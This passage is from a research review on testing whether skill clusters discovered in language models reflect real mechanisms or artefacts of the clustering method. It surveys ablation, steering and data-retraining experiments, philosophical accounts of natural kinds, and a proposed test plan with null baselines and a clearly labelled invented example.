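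The team had decided in advance that a model would pass if at least 50% of problems shifted and at least 70% of paraphrases stayed. Of the eight models, only Mistral-7B failed. But when exactly 70% of paraphrases stay, noise alone could shift up to 60% of problems, so a model could pass without responding to the requested approach.

The limits in the table are probably too high, however, because they depend on the original wording being special. If it is one wording among many, two paraphrases should end up in different clusters about as often as the original and a paraphrase do. For Qwen2.5-14B, that is 22% instead of 39%. The existing data would also allow a more direct comparison, using the share of problems whose original and two paraphrases fall into more than one cluster. For this model, that share must lie between 22% and 44%.

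Most of the models therefore still show the main finding, that asking for another approach changes the cluster more often than rewording the problem does. The cause of the change is less certain, because a new approach also changes the solution's length, layout and vocabulary. The test also can't show which parts of a model the clusters depend on. Goudarzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest disabling the components associated with one cluster to see whether the model gets worse mainly at problems that need that cluster's approach.

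### Disabling parts of a model

If a skill cluster has its own components in the model, disabling them, which researchers call ablation, should damage the model's predictions in that cluster and leave most of its other predictions intact. Nobody appears to have published a test that does this for each cluster in a discovered list and measures the effect on all the others.

The nearest large experiment, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), started from tasks that people had defined. The team tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To estimate how much each neuron contributes to the answer, the team multiplied the difference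 in its activation between the two questions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer.

The 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores overlapped by 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% between tasks in different domains. When the team clustered the tasks by this overlap, the clusters matched the four domains with an ARI of 0.78. They then disabled each task's top neurons and measured accuracy on the other 45 tasks.

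| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is much stronger evidence than a high silhouette score, because the loss of accuracy is a measurement the clustering did not use. Some of the tasks are near-duplicates, such as addition in digits and addition in words, which probably makes the effect within formal reasoning look larger. As a control, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from the reasoning tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the result. Still, four domains are a very coarse division, and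 modules at this level don't imply that a model has 400 separate skills.

An ablation also needs a comparison with disabling randomly chosen parts of the model. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), disabling hidden states chosen for their role in grammar reduced accuracy, but disabling random hidden states reduced it by almost as much. Researchers can also randomise the groups used in an intervention. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) removes group averages from sentence representations, which makes it much harder to identify grammatical structure from them or match sentences with their paraphrases. Removing the averages of randomly reassigned groups has hardly any effect. For skill clusters, the equivalent would be to shuffle samples between clusters before choosing what to disable.

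Clusters based on activations may also reflect information that a model holds but doesn't use. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) identified the activation values that best indicated whether a model was applying a skill. Replacing up to 256 of these values at the equals sign with their averages did not change accuracy on the skill in any of 32 cases. Activations could therefore separate two skills perfectly at a place in the model that neither skill depends on.

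Steering is a gentler intervention than ablation, and Venhoff and colleagues' reasoning categories passed a steering test. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) applies steering to clusters discovered among a text's possible continuations. It strengthens or suppresses the features behind one representative continuation, then measures whether the model's tendency to produce continuations from the whole cluster changes. This is close to the missing test, but the clusters group alternative continuations rather than predictions from many different texts. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares 13 clusters of SAE features with three null clusters, and its steering results were "suggestive but not definitive".

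### Skills without neurons of their own

A clean ablation is evidence for a cluster, but the cluster may still be real if the ablation is messy. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark showed why with small networks trained on two families of parity subtasks. Each family had three simple subtasks and a composite of all three. They tried to keep one composite and remove the other by pruning (permanently deleting neurons).

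They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the loss on the composite they wanted to keep, and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. They then trained the network on that composite for another 1,000 steps, which repaired some of the damage. Even when they pruned as far as they could without losing the wanted composite, they could often still recover part of the unwanted one. Some neurons were important for both families. The amount of overlap depended on the training seed, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted composite completely. The result of an ablation test on a single training run could therefore be unrepresentative.

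The two composites were separate skills by design, so a skill can exist without neurons of its own. Its mechanism may be spread over many neurons that also serve other skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark then trained the networks further on the wanted composite, with a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. They could then prune more neurons, and the unwanted composite did not recover at any level of pruning.

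If separate skills share neurons, their gradients may overlap, and QDG could merge them into one cluster. But a cluster can also correctly group predictions that share a mechanism even when nobody can remove that mechanism without damaging others, so a cluster may be a real skill without being a separable module.

The same team tried to remove everything from the language model Llama-3.2-1B except its ability to predict Python code. Deleting the components estimated to matter least for Python did less damage at first than deleting random ones, but the difference disappeared after further training. Both versions returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats with half the neurons and a fifth of the coordinates that carry information between layers removed. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a distinct set of Python neurons.

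The importance estimates were poor for some components, which weakens this evidence. On a logarithmic scale, their correlation with the measured effects of ablation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for the coordinates between layers, so the targeted pruning of those coordinates was almost random. The evidence is also limited because predicting Python is a broad ability that probably draws on many skills, including some for ordinary English.

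These results don't contradict those of Han and colleagues, who disabled a few critical neurons and measured the damage immediately. A skill can depend on a few critical neurons and also use many that it shares with other skills. Disabling the critical neurons would then look like removing a module, but trying to keep only that skill would show how many neurons it shares.

### Changing the training data

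Another intervention is to retrain a model with more or less of the data in one cluster, but dependencies between skills complicate this test. In the parity experiment where 27 of 40 networks learned the combination of four simple subtasks, the training data also included the subtasks on their own. When Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark left those out, none of 40 networks learned the combination within two billion samples. If a skill in a language model had similar prerequisites, training on its cluster alone could fail even if the cluster was correct.

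In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) removed or increased one pattern in otherwise normal training data. They used the same 3-million-parameter model design for which the "spacing fin" had earlier appeared on maps of susceptibility vectors. One direction in these vectors is associated with induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Wang and Murfet retrained the model with different weights on the tokens that stood out most in this direction, with four training runs per weight.

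At weight zero, the attention heads that perform induction hardly formed. At four times the normal weight, they formed earlier, and models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. So the vectors had identified data that the skill depends on. As a side effect, the susceptibilities for word endings, parts of words, numbers and opening brackets changed somewhat. The change for word endings is not surprising, because the chosen direction contrasts induction with word endings. The experiment used a continuous direction rather than a cluster, so it doesn't test where one skill ends and another begins.

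The spacing fin is closer to a cluster. When Wang and Murfet shortened long runs of spaces in the training text, the retrained model's map no longer had a coherent fin. When they lengthened runs of closing curly brackets, a new fin of brackets appeared. This second result is less conclusive because they drew the new map from the altered text, so some of the fin may reflect the many long runs of brackets in that text. Mapping the original model on the same text would show how much.

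Their most demanding test used networks that had to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correctly formed. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One checks that there are as many opening as closing brackets, and the other checks that the brackets are nested correctly. The rules give different answers only on sequences absent from training, such as "))((". The team used susceptibilities to identify training samples that should make the nesting rule harder to learn, then added similar samples to the data. All 100 networks trained on this data learned the counting rule, whereas some of those trained on the original data learned the nesting rule.

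Adding a second kind of sample made nesting more common, as intended. The team had predicted that the samples would do this by making the counting rule more complex, but the samples made the nesting rule simpler instead. These experiments are a good model for testing skill clusters because the measurements led to a prediction that could fail.

Other teams have fine-tuned models on discovered groups, but mainly to improve performance. *GradientSpace* trains a separate expert model on each gradient cluster of a mathematics dataset. Accuracy rose as the number of clusters increased to five, then levelled off or fell slightly. Each expert has less training data when there are more clusters, so this result doesn't mean that the dataset requires five skills. A stricter test would measure each expert on every cluster and check whether it improved most on the cluster it was trained on.

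Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, used directions in activation space instead of clusters. They ranked 50,000 mathematics solutions along each direction and fine-tuned a model on the half nearest one end. Choosing the best direction raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by up to 20%, and did better than selecting data by human-defined skills. To find that direction with less compute, they fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions for each of 20 candidates, and the results correlated at 0.73 with those of full training. But they measured overall mathematical accuracy, so their results don't show whether training on data chosen along one direction improves one skill or many.

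## What would show that skill clusters are found rather than imposed

All the tests of skill clusters on ordinary text are indirect, and which tests matter depends on what it means to find a cluster in a model. Statisticians and philosophers have argued about the same question for species, diseases and social classes.

### What counts as a real cluster

Hennig's *What are the true clusters?* (2015) distinguishes two aims of clustering. The realist aim is to discover groups that differ whether or not anyone divides the data. The constructive aim is to divide the data for a practical purpose, such as market segmentation, which is possible even without gaps between the groups. Michaud and colleagues have a realist aim, because they think a model has either learned a quantum or not.

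Even someone who believes real clusters exist has to decide what counts as one. In one of Hennig's examples, the data come from five bell-shaped clouds of points, two of which share a centre. The density of points has four peaks, and with a suitable cut-off there are three separate dense regions. K-means with k = 5 divides the points in yet another way. The distribution is fully known, but the number of true clusters still depends on the definition. For language models, "skill" could mean a mechanism in the network, a set of predictions that the model learns at the same time, or a set that it gets wrong together. These definitions could give three different lists of skills for one model.

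Hennig also cites a result that for every distribution with k peaks, there are others with arbitrarily more peaks that are too similar to distinguish from it with any amount of data. If each skill is a peak, the data could at best support a minimum number of skills, never exactly 400. Real categories also need not form clusters. Men's and women's answers to an attitude survey may overlap completely, and so may the gradients of two separate skills.

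Researchers could make any clustering true by choosing a definition of a cluster to suit it. To guard against this, Hennig says they should choose the definition for reasons other than the result it gives, and publish it. If they revise the definition after seeing the clusters, which often happens, they should confirm the result on new data.

These points suggest a working definition. For a stated meaning of "skill", a cluster is found to the extent that it reappears when researchers change choices that shouldn't matter, reappears more reliably than clusters formed from data without skills, and predicts something about the model that wasn't used in the clustering. The procedure has imposed it to the extent that it would have appeared even in data without skills.

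The clusters clearly shouldn't depend on the clustering seed. They also shouldn't depend on which tokens are sampled from a text collection, since a clustering should reveal structure in the source of the data and not accidents of sampling, as von Luxburg and Ben-David argue in *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering*. They may reasonably depend on the choice of layers, because that choice can be part of the question.

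### Usefulness as the standard

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, doubt that anyone can judge a clustering without knowing its purpose. If the purpose is to select training data, the natural test is whether the trained model improves, not whether another clustering produces similar groups.

Useful groups may reveal little about the model. Dividing temperatures into cold, mild and hot helps people choose clothes, although temperature is continuous. Saying that a model has a certain skill claims more than that a grouping is convenient. *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2015) offers a middle position, in which natural kinds are categories that would serve many different inquirers, not just us. A skill cluster that helped with training, predicting errors and repairing the model would be less tied to one purpose, but it could still be just part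 of a continuum.

The philosopher David Watson considers clustering algorithms, or something very much like them, essential to any effort to identify natural kinds, as Mollema (2024) recounts in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds*. Tom Sterkenburg objected that identifying kinds depends mainly on other things, especially the choice of how to measure distance. His objection applies to QDG, which relies heavily on the assumption that similar gradients mean a shared skill. In *Reply to Tom Sterkenburg's Commentary*, Watson (2023) counted such choices as part of the algorithm and named stability and generalisation as standards of success.

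Both standards are too weak on their own, since k-means can meet them on data spread evenly across an interval. Watson's original argument also included a stricter requirement, taken from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, that a hypothesis must pass tests that would probably have exposed its flaws. Under this requirement, stability counts as evidence only if data without skills would have failed the same test.

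### Agreement between independent methods

People believe a table is real partly because they see and feel its edges in the same place. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) turns this into a general test called robustness. Researchers apply several independent methods, look for results that stay the same across them, determine how far the agreement extends, and explain where it fails.

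Agreement between independent methods can be strong evidence that skill clusters are found rather than imposed. If each of m independent methods has a probability p of being wrong, the probability that all are wrong is p^m, which is 0.8% for three methods with p = 0.2. But if half of each method's risk comes from one assumption that all three share, they will all be wrong about 10% of the time, and adding a fourth method with the same assumption would hardly help.

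Wimsatt gives an example from biology. Michael Wade reviewed 12 mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour some groups of organisms over others. Nearly all predicted that group selection would rarely matter, yet it was a strong force in Wade's experiments with flour beetles. The models looked independent but shared unrealistic assumptions. Wade identified five, all unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three, and five models made all five.

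Agreement between two methods can also mislead if nobody has established how much of the pattern to expect by chance, as one of Wimsatt's own examples of a robust group shows. A 1971 study reported that the menstrual cycles of 135 women in college dormitories had synchronised into 17 groups, and that the same groups could be identified from who spent time with whom. *Women do not synchronize their menstrual cycles* (2006) re-examined that study and found that the synchrony within groups was no greater than chance.

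Skill clusters face both problems. Gradients, susceptibilities and loss curves are all computed from the loss on the correct token, so clusterings based on them could agree just because samples share that token. SAE activations aren't computed from the loss, but when a model is confident, they probably contain information about the token it is about to predict. Most of the methods also put each sample in a single group.

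Whether agreement between methods that share assumptions counts as evidence is disputed. Wimsatt would discount it, but it would meet a simple stability standard. Hennig would not expect methods that define clusters differently to agree, so their disagreement need not count against either method. A reasonable compromise is to treat agreement as evidence that is conditional on the shared assumptions. If two gradient methods agree, the clusters probably don't depend on the details of either method, but they may still depend on the use of gradients.

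Jonah Schupbach has proposed a more practical rule, that a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of this rule when the methods are theoretical models. Comparing clusterings of one network is more like measuring the same object in several ways, and the rule is clear to apply there. If shared tokens might explain why two clusterings agree, the next comparison should hold the token fixed.

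### Where one mechanism ends

Many philosophers define natural kinds by their causes. In Richard Boyd's theory, which Onishi and Serpico analyse, the members of a kind have similar properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* defends this view for diseases, where a process in the body explains why certain symptoms, outcomes and responses to treatment go together. By the same reasoning, a skill cluster would be real if one mechanism explained why a model learns and loses certain predictions together.

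Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention can't be removed from such definitions, because it partly determines which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. For example, Marks and colleagues found separate mechanisms behind the predictions of "to" after "excited" and after "asked us". A researcher interested in how the model recognises these phrases would split the cluster. If both mechanisms used the same components in the last layer, a researcher interested in how the model produces the word might keep it whole. A mechanism's boundary also depends on the threshold for including components. Counting every component whose removal raises the loss by at least 0.1 nats gives a larger mechanism than requiring 0.5 nats.

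*In Response to Craver* (2016), an essay on a philosophy blog, replies that several mechanisms can sustain one kind, so nobody has to pick one. This doesn't settle where each mechanism ends. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, avoids the problem by defining kinds through the stability of their properties, without requiring a mechanism. But Onishi and Serpico think accounts without causes can't justify some scientific inferences, and that a richer causal account makes kinds depend on the investigator's interests again. Likewise, a stable skill cluster with no known mechanism gives little reason to expect that disabling a component will affect every skill in it.

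Craver's argument does not make the clusters arbitrary, however, because the network determines which components exceed the threshold the researcher chooses. Reporting results for several thresholds would show how much the clusters depend on that choice.

### Whether several levels of detail can be real

Watson accepts kinds at several levels and calls each solution "the right answer to a different question". Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, similarly argues that different kinds in one field can serve different aims. Wimsatt considers a level real if researchers can detect it in several ways. Coarse descriptions are often more robust because many changes in fine detail do not affect them.

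The quanta hypothesis, by contrast, treats one level of grouping as special. If quanta are indivisible, coarser groups are collections of skills and finer groups are fragments of skills. The two positions are compatible if each finer group fits inside a single coarser one. If the groups cut across each other, both groupings may still be real, as with sorting addition problems by digit position or by whether they require carrying, but a list that puts each sample in only one group can't contain both.

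Accepting every level would make the claim impossible to test, since any k could be the answer to some question, so each level needs its own evidence. Wimsatt also describes systems that are clearly real as wholes but divide into radically different parts depending on the criterion. A language model might have a clear division between code and prose but no single correct way to divide either one further.

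### A test plan

Researchers should first write down what they mean by a skill and which results would count against it. They should then choose one set of samples to use for all the models, which could be the PolyPythias runs. The samples might be 20,000 tokens from The Pile, with at least 50 occurrences of each included token and half the samples held back. They should leave out near-duplicate passages. If they want a loss limit like QDG's, they should keep only tokens that meet it in every model.

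The next step is to measure the noise by repeating the whole procedure on one model, including every random step.

After that, researchers change one thing at a time: the number of clusters k, the similarity measure, the algorithm, the layers, the training seed and the model size. They vary the algorithm because different algorithms often give drastically different results, as Ben-David (2018) stresses in *Clustering*. Ten runs at each of two model sizes, 14 and 70 million parameters, give 45 pairs of runs within each size and 100 pairs between sizes. Size matters only if the scores between sizes are lower than noise and differences between runs would explain. A few combined changes are also worth trying, because a cluster might survive a new similarity measure at k = 100 but not at k = 400.

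Researchers can use the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to compare two clusterings with the same number of clusters, and the adjusted Wallace index, computed in both directions, to compare two with different numbers. They should also record, for each cluster, the share of its pairs of samples that stay together in the other clustering.

All these comparisons then need to be run on null data. For comparisons between models, the null data must preserve the similarity between the models too. Let a_i and b_i be the vectors for sample i in models A and B, after subtracting each model's average. An artificial sample then has the vectors

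ã = (1/√n) Σ g_i a_i and b̃ = (1/√n) Σ g_i b_i

where n is the number of real samples and the g_i are random weights from a standard normal distribution, the same for both models. Many such samples form a bell-shaped cloud with the observed correlations within and between the models, but no clusters. If researchers drew the weights separately for each model, the ARI between the null clusterings would be close to 0, and almost any agreement between the real models would look impressive.

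A second baseline measures how much of the agreement comes from token identity. Researchers take one of the two clusterings and shuffle its labels among samples with the same correct token. If S is the average ARI after many such shuffles, the agreement beyond tokens is

(ARI − S) / (1 − S)

This has the same form as the ARI's correction for chance. A score of 0 means tokens explain all the agreement. If every cluster contained all the samples of one token and nothing else, S would be 1 and the score would be undefined, because there would be no further agreement to measure. Shuffling only among samples with the same token and the same kind of source text would be an even stricter test.

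Researchers next measure prediction strength on the held-back samples. They also test any written description of a cluster on its new members and on other samples with the same tokens.

The last step is to intervene on a single cluster. Researchers use half of the cluster's samples to choose model components, then disable those components. They measure the change in loss on the other half, on samples outside the cluster with the same tokens, and on all other clusters. They repeat this with random components and with components chosen for a shuffled cluster.

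For gradient clusters, the intervention must not be too small. If θ stands for the model's weights and Δ for a small change to them, the change in the loss on sample i is approximately

L_i(θ + Δ) − L_i(θ) ≈ ∇L_i(θ) · Δ

QDG clusters samples whose gradients point the same way, and these samples will improve or worsen together after any small change in the weights. Testing whether they do would therefore confirm QDG's clusters even if they weren't skills. Disabling whole attention heads or retraining the model without a cluster's text is a more independent check.

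The intervention can also test the cluster's boundary. Researchers can rank samples by their distance from the cluster's centre and plot the damage in that order. The damage should drop sharply at the boundary if the cluster is a separate skill, but fade gradually across it if the algorithm has divided a continuum.

### What each view predicts

In the table, "continuum" means that the model handles samples in ways that differ by degree, and "artefact" means that the groups reflect the procedure or the tokens rather than the model's mechanisms.

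| Test | Discrete skills | Nested hierarchy | Continuum | Artefact of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clustering seed | High ARI near the right k | High ARI at several values of k | Low or high, depending on the amount of data | Low or high, but similar to the baselines |
| New k | Small k merges skills, large k splits them arbitrarily | Nesting clearly above null data | Nesting similar to null data | Nesting similar to null data |
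| New similarity measure | Same groups, if both measures detect the skills | Same tree, perhaps cut at other levels | Neighbours stay close but boundaries move | Groups change with the measure |
| New training seed | Same groups, if the runs learn the same skills | Broad groups agree more than narrow ones | Agreement similar to null data | No agreement beyond tokens |
| Disabling a cluster's components | Damage drops sharply at the edge | Sharp drops at more than one level | Damage fades across the edge | Damage unrelated to the cluster once tokens are matched |

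### An invented example

Suppose a researcher uses a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to cluster 10,000 samples into 400 groups. These numbers are invented.

| Change | ARI | ARI on null data | ARI after shuffling within tokens | Agreement beyond tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New clustering seed | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| New similarity measure | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| New training seed | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
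| Larger model | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The shuffled scores show that tokens account for nearly all the agreement between training runs. Within one model, the clusters consistently separate different uses of the same token, with a score of 0.65, but another training run separates those uses quite differently. So although every ARI is well above its value on null data, the first two columns of scores are not enough to conclude that the model's skills are stable and that other training runs learn many of them too.

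Suppose the researcher also compares the 400 clusters with 100 coarser ones and gets an adjusted Wallace index of 0.91, while the same comparison on the null data gives 0.88. The 0.91 is then only weak evidence of a hierarchy.

Some skills may be real even if the averages don't show them. The researcher checks each cluster separately and finds that 40 of the 400 persist across training runs better than they do in 99% of the shuffles. About four would do so by chance. One of the 40 contains closing quotation marks that follow a question. Disabling its components in the original model raises the loss by 1.2 nats on held-back members, 0.2 on other closing quotation marks and 0.1 elsewhere, and the effect drops sharply at the cluster's edge. Disabling random components raises the loss by 0.1 everywhere. This would be good evidence that this one cluster was found rather than imposed, and a reason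 to test the other 39, but it would not support the claim that the model has 400 skills.

### Results that would not separate the views

A high ARI between repeats on one model is compatible with every column of the table of predictions. A low ARI between training runs is almost as ambiguous. If repeats on one model agree well, clustering noise can't explain the low score, but the runs may have learned different discrete skills, or they may divide a continuum in different places. The parity networks of Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark show that learning different discrete skills is a realistic possibility.

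Beating the bell-shaped null data would not rule out a curved or uneven continuum. Researchers could add null data with these shapes, but they can't try every one. The test at the cluster's edge is more direct, though it can also mislead. If most tokens depend on several skills, samples near the edge will depend on the disabled skill to different degrees, and the damage will fade gradually even if the skills are discrete. Restricting the test to samples that seem to depend on only one skill would help, but identifying them requires some assumption about what the skills are.

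A hierarchy with branches at every scale, like the one in Brill's percolation theory, would be especially hard to distinguish from a continuum because neither has a preferred number of clusters. The only remaining difference in the table would be whether the finer groups nest better than they do in null data, and with hundreds of clusters the null index may already be close to 1.
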